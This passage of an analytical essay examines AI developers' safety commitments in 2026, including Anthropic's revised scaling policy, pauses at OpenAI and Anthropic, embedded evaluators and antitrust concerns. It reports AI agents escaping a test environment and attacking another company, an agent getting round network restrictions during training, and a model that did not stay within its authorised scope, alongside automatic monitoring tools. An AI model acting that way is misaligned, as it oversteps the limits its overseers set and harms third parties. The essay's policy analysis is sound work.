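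Both p and C in the acceptance condition had risen. The trigger was more likely to fire than in 2023, and if it fired, the company would now lose its place at the frontier. The company had already gained much of B, such as the trust of staff and customers.

The commitment also stopped motivating staff. Karnofsky found that they had worked urgently towards the ASL-3 safeguards because these were difficult but possible. For the next level, they could either try projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

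### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not and make its decisions more transparent. The new version dropped the commitment to pause and separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the industry should do. The table summarises that division as of July 2026.

| What models can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
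|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons | Extend such protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security that can withstand most state attacks |
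| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and test models' behaviour and safeguards | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, the company's own leaders and models with dangerous goals |

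Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row, but says it can guarantee nothing by itself in the last, so its commitments fall furthest short of its recommendations where the danger is greatest. Williams and Freund stress that the company lowered no existing protection. But it dropped its promise to write an affirmative case on misalignment once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, and it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why.

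Two additions partly make up for the lost promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must cover all the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve any report in which Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models.

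The company will still delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must match their safeguards before continuing. Neither rule applies if a rival is close behind and nobody can tell how careful it is, which is probably the most likely situation because developers see little of one another's internal models.

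Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong protections and could weaken them if a rival fell short. It now starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. This difference could determine the outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. Developers that all followed the old rule would hold back until one of them broke it, but under the new rule each might go ahead while waiting for evidence that the others were holding back.

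### Losing ground to less careful rivals

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It concedes that this had not yet happened.

The models of competition support part of this argument. In Gan's model of three equal labs, a lab that slows down alone still reduces the danger, but only 27 percent as much as a common rule would. For a lone pause to make the world less safe, Anthropic would have to be more careful than the companies that overtake it, or do valuable safety research that they would not do. Its leaders evidently believe both. They would also have commercial reasons to want to believe this, since the company was recently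 valued at about $380 billion, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

Karnofsky goes further and denies that developers were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. He thinks some companies not far behind would have treated a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity, whatever it signalled about the danger. If he is right, those companies act as if the hazard were below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, and no conditional promise would have restrained them.

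Karnofsky also expects a long interval between when a company can no longer show its models are safe and when it can convince others they are dangerous. The ASL-3 case had already lasted nine months. A company that paused at the start of such an interval might look alarmist and have less influence later. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone could specify them in advance.

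His explanation for the change differs from the policy's. He writes that the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. In an announcement quoted by City AM, the company complained that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. These motives are compatible, but an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered.

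### The reason not to declare a threshold

The other reason concerns measurement. Anthropic's policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky writes that he sensed "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that safeguards for the next level were on track.

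An example with invented figures shows how strong such pressure could be. Suppose a company would itself lose D if it released a dangerous model, thinks the chance that its model is dangerous is q, and must pay C if it declares that the model has crossed the threshold. If it counts only its own losses, it declares when

qD > C.

Let D be 1,000 units. If declaring requires safeguards that lose the company 5 units, it declares once it sees a 0.5 percent chance of danger. If declaring requires a pause that loses it 500 units, it waits until the chance reaches 50 percent. The same test results can therefore lead the company to declare under the first policy but not under the second.

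Version 3.0 relieves this pressure by reducing C. A finding of high risk no longer obliges Anthropic to stop, so the company loses less by reporting it, but the finding also provides less protection. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky wants outside review but considers it untested. Reviewers would see highly sensitive information, the company would have little recourse if they judged it unfairly, and many of the qualified people have social or financial ties to its staff. The new policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk.

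Anthropic had found a better approach for a threshold with less burdensome consequences. Two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Because it would do similar work whatever it concluded, it had less to gain from finding that the model was below the threshold. A company can act as if a threshold has been reached when that means writing a report, but hardly when it means pausing for several years.

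Karnofsky's admission embarrasses his employer, which makes it more believable than praise would be. However, it also supports a change he had been urging for about a year, and he has family and financial ties to the company. The February announcement gives his account some independent support, because pressure matters most when a judgement is subjective, and the company had acknowledged the subjectivity before it changed the policy. Karnofsky adds that he doesn't think Anthropic actually made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders have mostly the word of the people who were under pressure for that.

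### People who had relied on the promise

Many people had believed, with good reason, that the old policy was binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called it "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Some employees had defended it just as firmly. One told a sceptic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were very clear, and a prominent critic says employees assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

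In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Other critics say Anthropic used the old promise to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss its opponents, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules.

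If they are right, Anthropic gained part of B by appearing to accept a C that it never had to bear. People who took jobs or moderated their criticism because of the promise cannot undo those decisions. The next developer to make such a promise will also find it harder to win trust, even if it means to keep its word.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that he never expected such policies to lead to a substantial voluntary pause. He hoped they would make companies work harder on safeguards and give regulators something to build on. He accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Another employee, who supports the new version, wrote that using such firm language in 2023 and 2024 was poor judgement and deserved criticism.

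He also rejects the idea that Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked, because the change took a year from when he began pushing for it in February 2025. This shows revision took effort, but a year is short compared with the pause the old policy might have required. His better argument is that Anthropic announced the change before any model had crossed the higher thresholds, which gave outsiders notice they would not have had if the company had invoked an escape clause on the day a model crossed one.

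Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and then used the escape clause, or dropped the promise openly and added other measures. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risk, and they fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They also think that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals.

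Their list leaves out smaller promises. Anthropic could have kept a limited delay of, say, three months, or reserved a fixed share of its computing power for safety once a model crossed a threshold. Either would have reduced C without bringing it close to zero. Nothing in the company's explanation shows that either promise would have been unworkable, although Karnofsky's general distrust of rigid commitments would apply to both.

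### Revisions and reports since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remained free to pause even where the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic agreed to disclose, at a high level, every redaction in its public Risk Reports, but it promised the fully unredacted text to at least 200 regular staff instead of sharing it with all of them.

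The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to settle. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and in July it added that a model would not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress steady. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools kept it at the usual rate, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That may well be correct, but the definition also determines when compulsory outside review and the remaining promises to delay can apply, and Anthropic changed it while its models were getting closer to the threshold.

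Anthropic has published the promised reports. The first Risk Report came out with version 3.0, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, near the end of the permitted six months, which ran to 24 August. Some of its claims are modest, such as that Anthropic's safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from a model with pervasive hidden misalignment, a condition it considers very unlikely. Under the old policy, the company would have had more reason to avoid such an admission. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of the company's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

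The Roadmap has also produced results. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. The company had said it was moderately confident of success. Because Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it, the result is better evidence of useful work than of what the company would do if a goal conflicted with a launch.

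### What one company's record can establish

The sequence of events fits the acceptance condition well. Anthropic kept its promise while the demands were easy to meet, invested heavily when they became harder, and withdrew the part that might have forced it to pause. But this pattern doesn't establish Anthropic's motives, because a company that cared only about profit would have acted in much the same way as one that sincerely believed pausing alone would make the world more dangerous. Nor can anyone measure the policy's effect on Anthropic's safeguards, because no one can observe what the company would have done without it.

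Anthropic's future conduct could show which explanation is right better than further statements of motive. If fear of less careful rivals was the main reason, Anthropic should accept strict limits when its competitors demonstrably do, even if those limits are a considerable burden. If the consequences under the old policy were distorting its assessments, its reports should now include more unwelcome findings.

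The company has since shown that it can pause without the old promise. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. Later that month, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. If the policy's remaining terms required that pause, they bind the company more than its critics expected. If its leaders chose to pause without being required to, the decision reflects their judgement at the time, and they remain free to reverse it.

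## Case history: pauses and joint pledges in 2026

By the end of November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back work anyway. Only one of the decisions in the table clearly followed from a capability threshold that a company had published beforehand.

| When | Decision | What prompted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses work on its Astra model | Signs that the model might reach the "Critical" cyber level | OpenAI confirms the level on 1 September and begins a limited release two days later |
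| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | A security incident in July | Training resumes |
| September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promise to admit embedded evaluators | The July incident and faster progress; for OpenAI, also a rival's pledge | Evaluators get in, but without full access |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Agents evading restrictions | OpenAI has a newer model by late November |
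| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of the model's conduct | OpenAI has a newer model by late November |
| September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Incidents and political pressure | No limit on speed |
| November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next model | Its leaders' judgement | Anthropic is to review the delay in January |

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

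In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed over the following two months. The law firm Holland & Knight's analysis, *AI Pacing Agreements*, reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards), slowed its other development and paused work on Astra.

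OpenAI had a second reason for caution. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework, for cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as the company's first model at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company had restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

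The most serious result possible under OpenAI's framework delayed Astra's release by some weeks and kept most customers from the model's strongest cyber abilities, but did not stop the release. OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified Critical-standard safeguards. It is hard to say whether it kept that promise, because it was choosing the safeguards and rewriting the framework during those same weeks.

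OpenAI began a broader pause in September after an agent got round network restrictions during training, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition only the company could judge. It later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but the report gives no figure. By late November OpenAI had rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as high-risk for self-improvement, so it had evidently resumed at least some testing.

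OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The news came out on 28 September. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had released the original Astra despite its being Critical for cybersecurity, but withheld the successor because of its behaviour. A commitment that tests only capability would have missed the problem that stopped the later release.

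OpenAI made one more promise that summer, this one enforced by software. According to Fortune (2026), new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model and pause the work automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Because the pause is automatic, no executive has to decide in the middle of a race whether to honour the promise. Anthropic built a similar tool, which blocks suspicious actions and ends the task. Such a trigger may fire often (a high p in the acceptance condition), but each false alarm interrupts one piece of work instead of delaying a whole model (a small C).

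### What employees said they wanted

In late July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed it, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Fortune reports that the signatories used the statement to ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make slowing down possible. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a later pause, with the support of a third party, rather than an immediate one.

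That preference roughly fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each developer would hold back if it could rely on the others to do the same. The 267 people who signed anonymously could not have been seeking public credit, so their signatures are somewhat better evidence of sincere concern. But nobody gave up pay, a product or a lead by signing. Three quarters of the signatures also came from two companies, so they are weaker evidence about the other developers that a common rule would need to cover.

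### The September proposal and the evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models' capabilities (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI was advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the July incident, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as poorly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

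One reason was a trend across the industry and the other was an accident at a rival, and neither was a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Amodei also argued that extra time for research had become more useful. He wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have given researchers little to study, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out attacks in any significant way. Current models can, so he argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

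Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators. Democratic countries and their companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally governments would seek an agreement with China and others. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, evaluators would have continuing access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

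Rivals responded quickly. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's promise leading to another's. However, admitting evaluators demands much less of a developer than slowing down.

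Both companies have kept it only in part. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies let evaluators in but don't give them an employee's full access, because protecting intellectual property makes this expensive and awkward. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

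METR's visit began a month before the pledge, so the pledge could not have been the original reason for it. Even with redactions, rivals and the public learned something from the review about Anthropic's speed that they could not have measured themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such information helps sustain restraint if others get it in time to respond.

Evaluators also need independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. It also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one client has a reason to avoid losing that client, though neither fact shows that anyone softened a finding.

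### The White House Accord

Amodei's second step needed government support, but President Trump had rejected a slowdown. On 29 September, Trump instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

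Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little by signing the accord, since they had already promised to admit evaluators. The accord required more of companies that had not made that promise. Without published audits, outsiders will struggle to tell which signatories comply.

### Two statements on 30 November

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, after raising about $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time. He said in a post, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), that the company had delayed pretraining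 its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic delayed this stage for its latest model from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its safety progress by January.

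Amodei called a six-week pause substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. But the actual loss is probably smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei concedes will make up for some of the delay.

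Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow. It adds that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

In another of the experiments, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company may still use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

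How much such a wait slows a company depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it makes research k times as fast as its predecessor did, a wait of W days sets the company back by

W(1 − 1/k) days.

If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait delays progress by about 2.3 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. If the new model doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore delays progress more as self-improvement gets faster, and nobody has to measure a threshold. Someone still has to check which work the new model does, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself draws the line between capability and safety research.

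In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer absurdly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. The six waits would total 84 days, but by the formula above they would set Anthropic back by only 42 days if each generation doubled the speed of research. He compares the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop.

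OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. It argues that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under its proposed standards, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit reports that the criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

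OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the number. OpenAI promised to publish its progress on this measure even though the information is commercially sensitive. According to UA.News, Pachocki acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, so rivals cannot yet compare their figures.

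Publishing the figure is a concession, because it shows competitors how fast OpenAI is advancing. The rest of the statement commits the company to little for now. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold, date or penalty, and does not say what the government should do. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, but without a trigger nobody can tell when that promise would apply.

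### Why the companies held back

The companies say they acted out of fear of a shared disaster, and some of their conduct that drew little publicity at the time fits that explanation. Fortune reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the July incident. The company's share prospectus of 26 October, as quoted by Tech Trenches, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to a new model. The disclosure appeared in a list of risks to investors, which also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to competitors.

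Six weeks looks like a short response if a group of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. Amodei argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely. thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can do this safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

Reputation better explains the timing and form of several decisions. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had publicly embarrassed it, and a pause is easy for customers and politicians to understand. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that seeks a reputation for safety can spread safe practices whatever its motive, but only those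 that recruits and rivals can see.

The companies may also be preparing for new laws. Amodei's second essay appeared as Anthropic was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). One Democratic congressman, Greg Casar, already had a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. A company that expects regulation has reason to try out a mild version, such as the 14-day wait, and offer it as a model.

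Anthropic's private lobbying would be better evidence than its essays. In October, a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress became public. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy lead promised to revise that provision, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law. He also proposed that regulators could block models posing an unacceptable risk. The next bill Anthropic supports should help show whether it changed its mind in those six weeks or had asked for less in private than in public.

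Commercial advantage is the most cynical explanation. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic first suggested a slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. As quoted by the legal publication Lawfare, Anthropic expected in June to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, a condition that might never be met. The November delay was a small commitment, but it did not depend on rivals, so the company could begin to keep it at once.

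Anthropic kept releasing products throughout. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and two more models came out ten days before the share listing. The company's shares then rose 15.9 percent on the day of the second essay, but the rise is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay. They had known about it since October, and a stock index was adding the company that day, which obliged some funds to buy.

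OpenAI might have shelved its model even if it cared only about sales, because customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Tsoy's market model predicts this sort of investment in ordinary safety. The delay to Anthropic's pretraining brought customers no visible benefit, so it is better evidence of concern about catastrophe, or of a wish to appear concerned. On the public record, reputation and upcoming laws explain the form of most of these decisions, though genuine fear may still explain why the companies made them.

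### Who would carry the burden

Some critics accept that the large companies are sincere but still object to the rules they propose. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself. The American Conservative calls the 2026 proposals a cartel that would impose burdens only rich, established companies could bear. It suggests that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, may be the greatest long-term challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI.

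An invented figure of $25 million a year for testing, audits and evaluators illustrates the charge. That would be 5 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05 percent for one that earns $50 billion. A compulsory wait before using a new model also hurts a challenger trying to catch up.

Anthropic's main reply is that the rules would exempt small companies. Its June framework, as summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Lawfare points out that California's and New York's laws use a similar revenue threshold, but that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden of compliance.

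The economist Alex Tabarrok also argues in reply, according to UA.News, that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the public is watching the debate over AI and distrusts the industry. But the leaked bill was a private proposal until someone published it. Albergotti (2025), a technology editor, concluded in the opinion piece *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their concern, though sincere people can still write rules that suit them.

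The charge is weakest against unilateral promises, because when Anthropic delays its own model, smaller rivals gain six weeks on it. It is stronger against laws and joint limits, and strongest when these affect open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights. A size-based exemption does not help an open-weight developer that grows large. If a dangerous capability triggers a duty to keep the weights secret, a company like OpenAI can add security and continue to sell access, but an open-weight developer cannot release the model in its usual way. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the model is dangerous, so false alarms matter most to open-weight developers.

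### When restraint becomes an unlawful agreement

American companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a company that slows down on its own, because there is no agreement. But the law firm Holland & Knight warns that if two competitors agree to slow down, a court could treat this as a pact to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

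*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and it describes four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, have one auditor test all their models and all pause if any model fails, or pause because the law requires it. The second and third versions most clearly involve an agreement between competitors, since each company can decide alone in the first and the government decides in the fourth.

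Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial joint testing and information sharing. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these conversations would be about joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

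Within a week, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in California, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they seek an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a class of consumers.

The complaint in Buist v. Anthropic relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer, his rivals' support as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present these statements as proof of intent, but they do not allege that the safety concerns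 are fake.

These are allegations, and public support for slowing down falls short of an agreement on how much to slow down. But the case exposes a conflict between law and theory, because the plaintiffs cite as evidence of a conspiracy the same public promises that could help developers hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range.

The threat of damages gives a developer another reason to refuse a joint commitment. Suppose a slowdown cost consumers 1,000 units, a court could therefore award 3,000, and a developer saw a 5 percent chance of having to pay it all. The expected loss would be 150 units, so a commitment worth 100 to the developer would no longer be worth making, even with a perfect test and no other costs.

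American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department, suggested that existing law was sufficient but invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held that job, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

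A 2014 policy statement reassured companies that share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they do not exchange plans, prices or similar secrets. Mondaq considers it a useful model for sharing information about AI dangers, but says it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies therefore face much less legal risk in sharing a new jailbreak than in agreeing that they will all stop at a jailbreak success rate of 1 percent.

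Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust waiver a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

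The FTC is also investigating the companies. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 30 September an official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July incident. If so, the September call for a slowdown cannot have caused it. The commission enforces both consumer-protection and antitrust law, and an inquiry into safety might push companies towards caution while the lawsuit penalises them for coordinating on it.

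Antitrust law has not stopped the companies from talking to one another, but it may have affected what they promised. Both statements of 30 November describe steps a company would take on its own and leave common limits to future laws or standards. A law that set those limits would remove most of the need for competitors to agree on them.

### The missing comparison

As with Anthropic's scaling policy, nobody can observe what these companies would have done without their promises. Tech Trenches notes that, in the case of Anthropic's delay, no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The prospectus makes it more believable that the company postponed something, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. But it doesn't show whether a chip shortage, an engineering problem or the share listing would have delayed the model anyway.

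OpenAI's record also doesn't show whether its commitments changed its decisions. The company might have restricted Astra without a Critical threshold, since selling powerful hacking tools to everyone would have invited lawsuits and regulation. It might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any public framework. Comparing OpenAI with a developer that made no promises would not settle the question, because all the developers saw the same incidents and faced many of the same political pressures.

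Embedded evaluators could in future help show why a company delayed training or a release. If the company gave them its training and release schedule before each round of tests, they could compare the plan with what happened and record the reasons for every change. This would help them distinguish a delay prompted by a test result from one already planned, though they still would not know what the company would have planned without the promise.

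## Comparison with chemicals, nuclear power and insurance

Researchers could compare chemical companies that joined a voluntary safety programme with those that stayed out, because federal law made most of them report the toxic chemicals they released. No such comparison exists for AI. Nuclear operators and insurers also have decades of experience with promises of this kind, but their results are harder to interpret.

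### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

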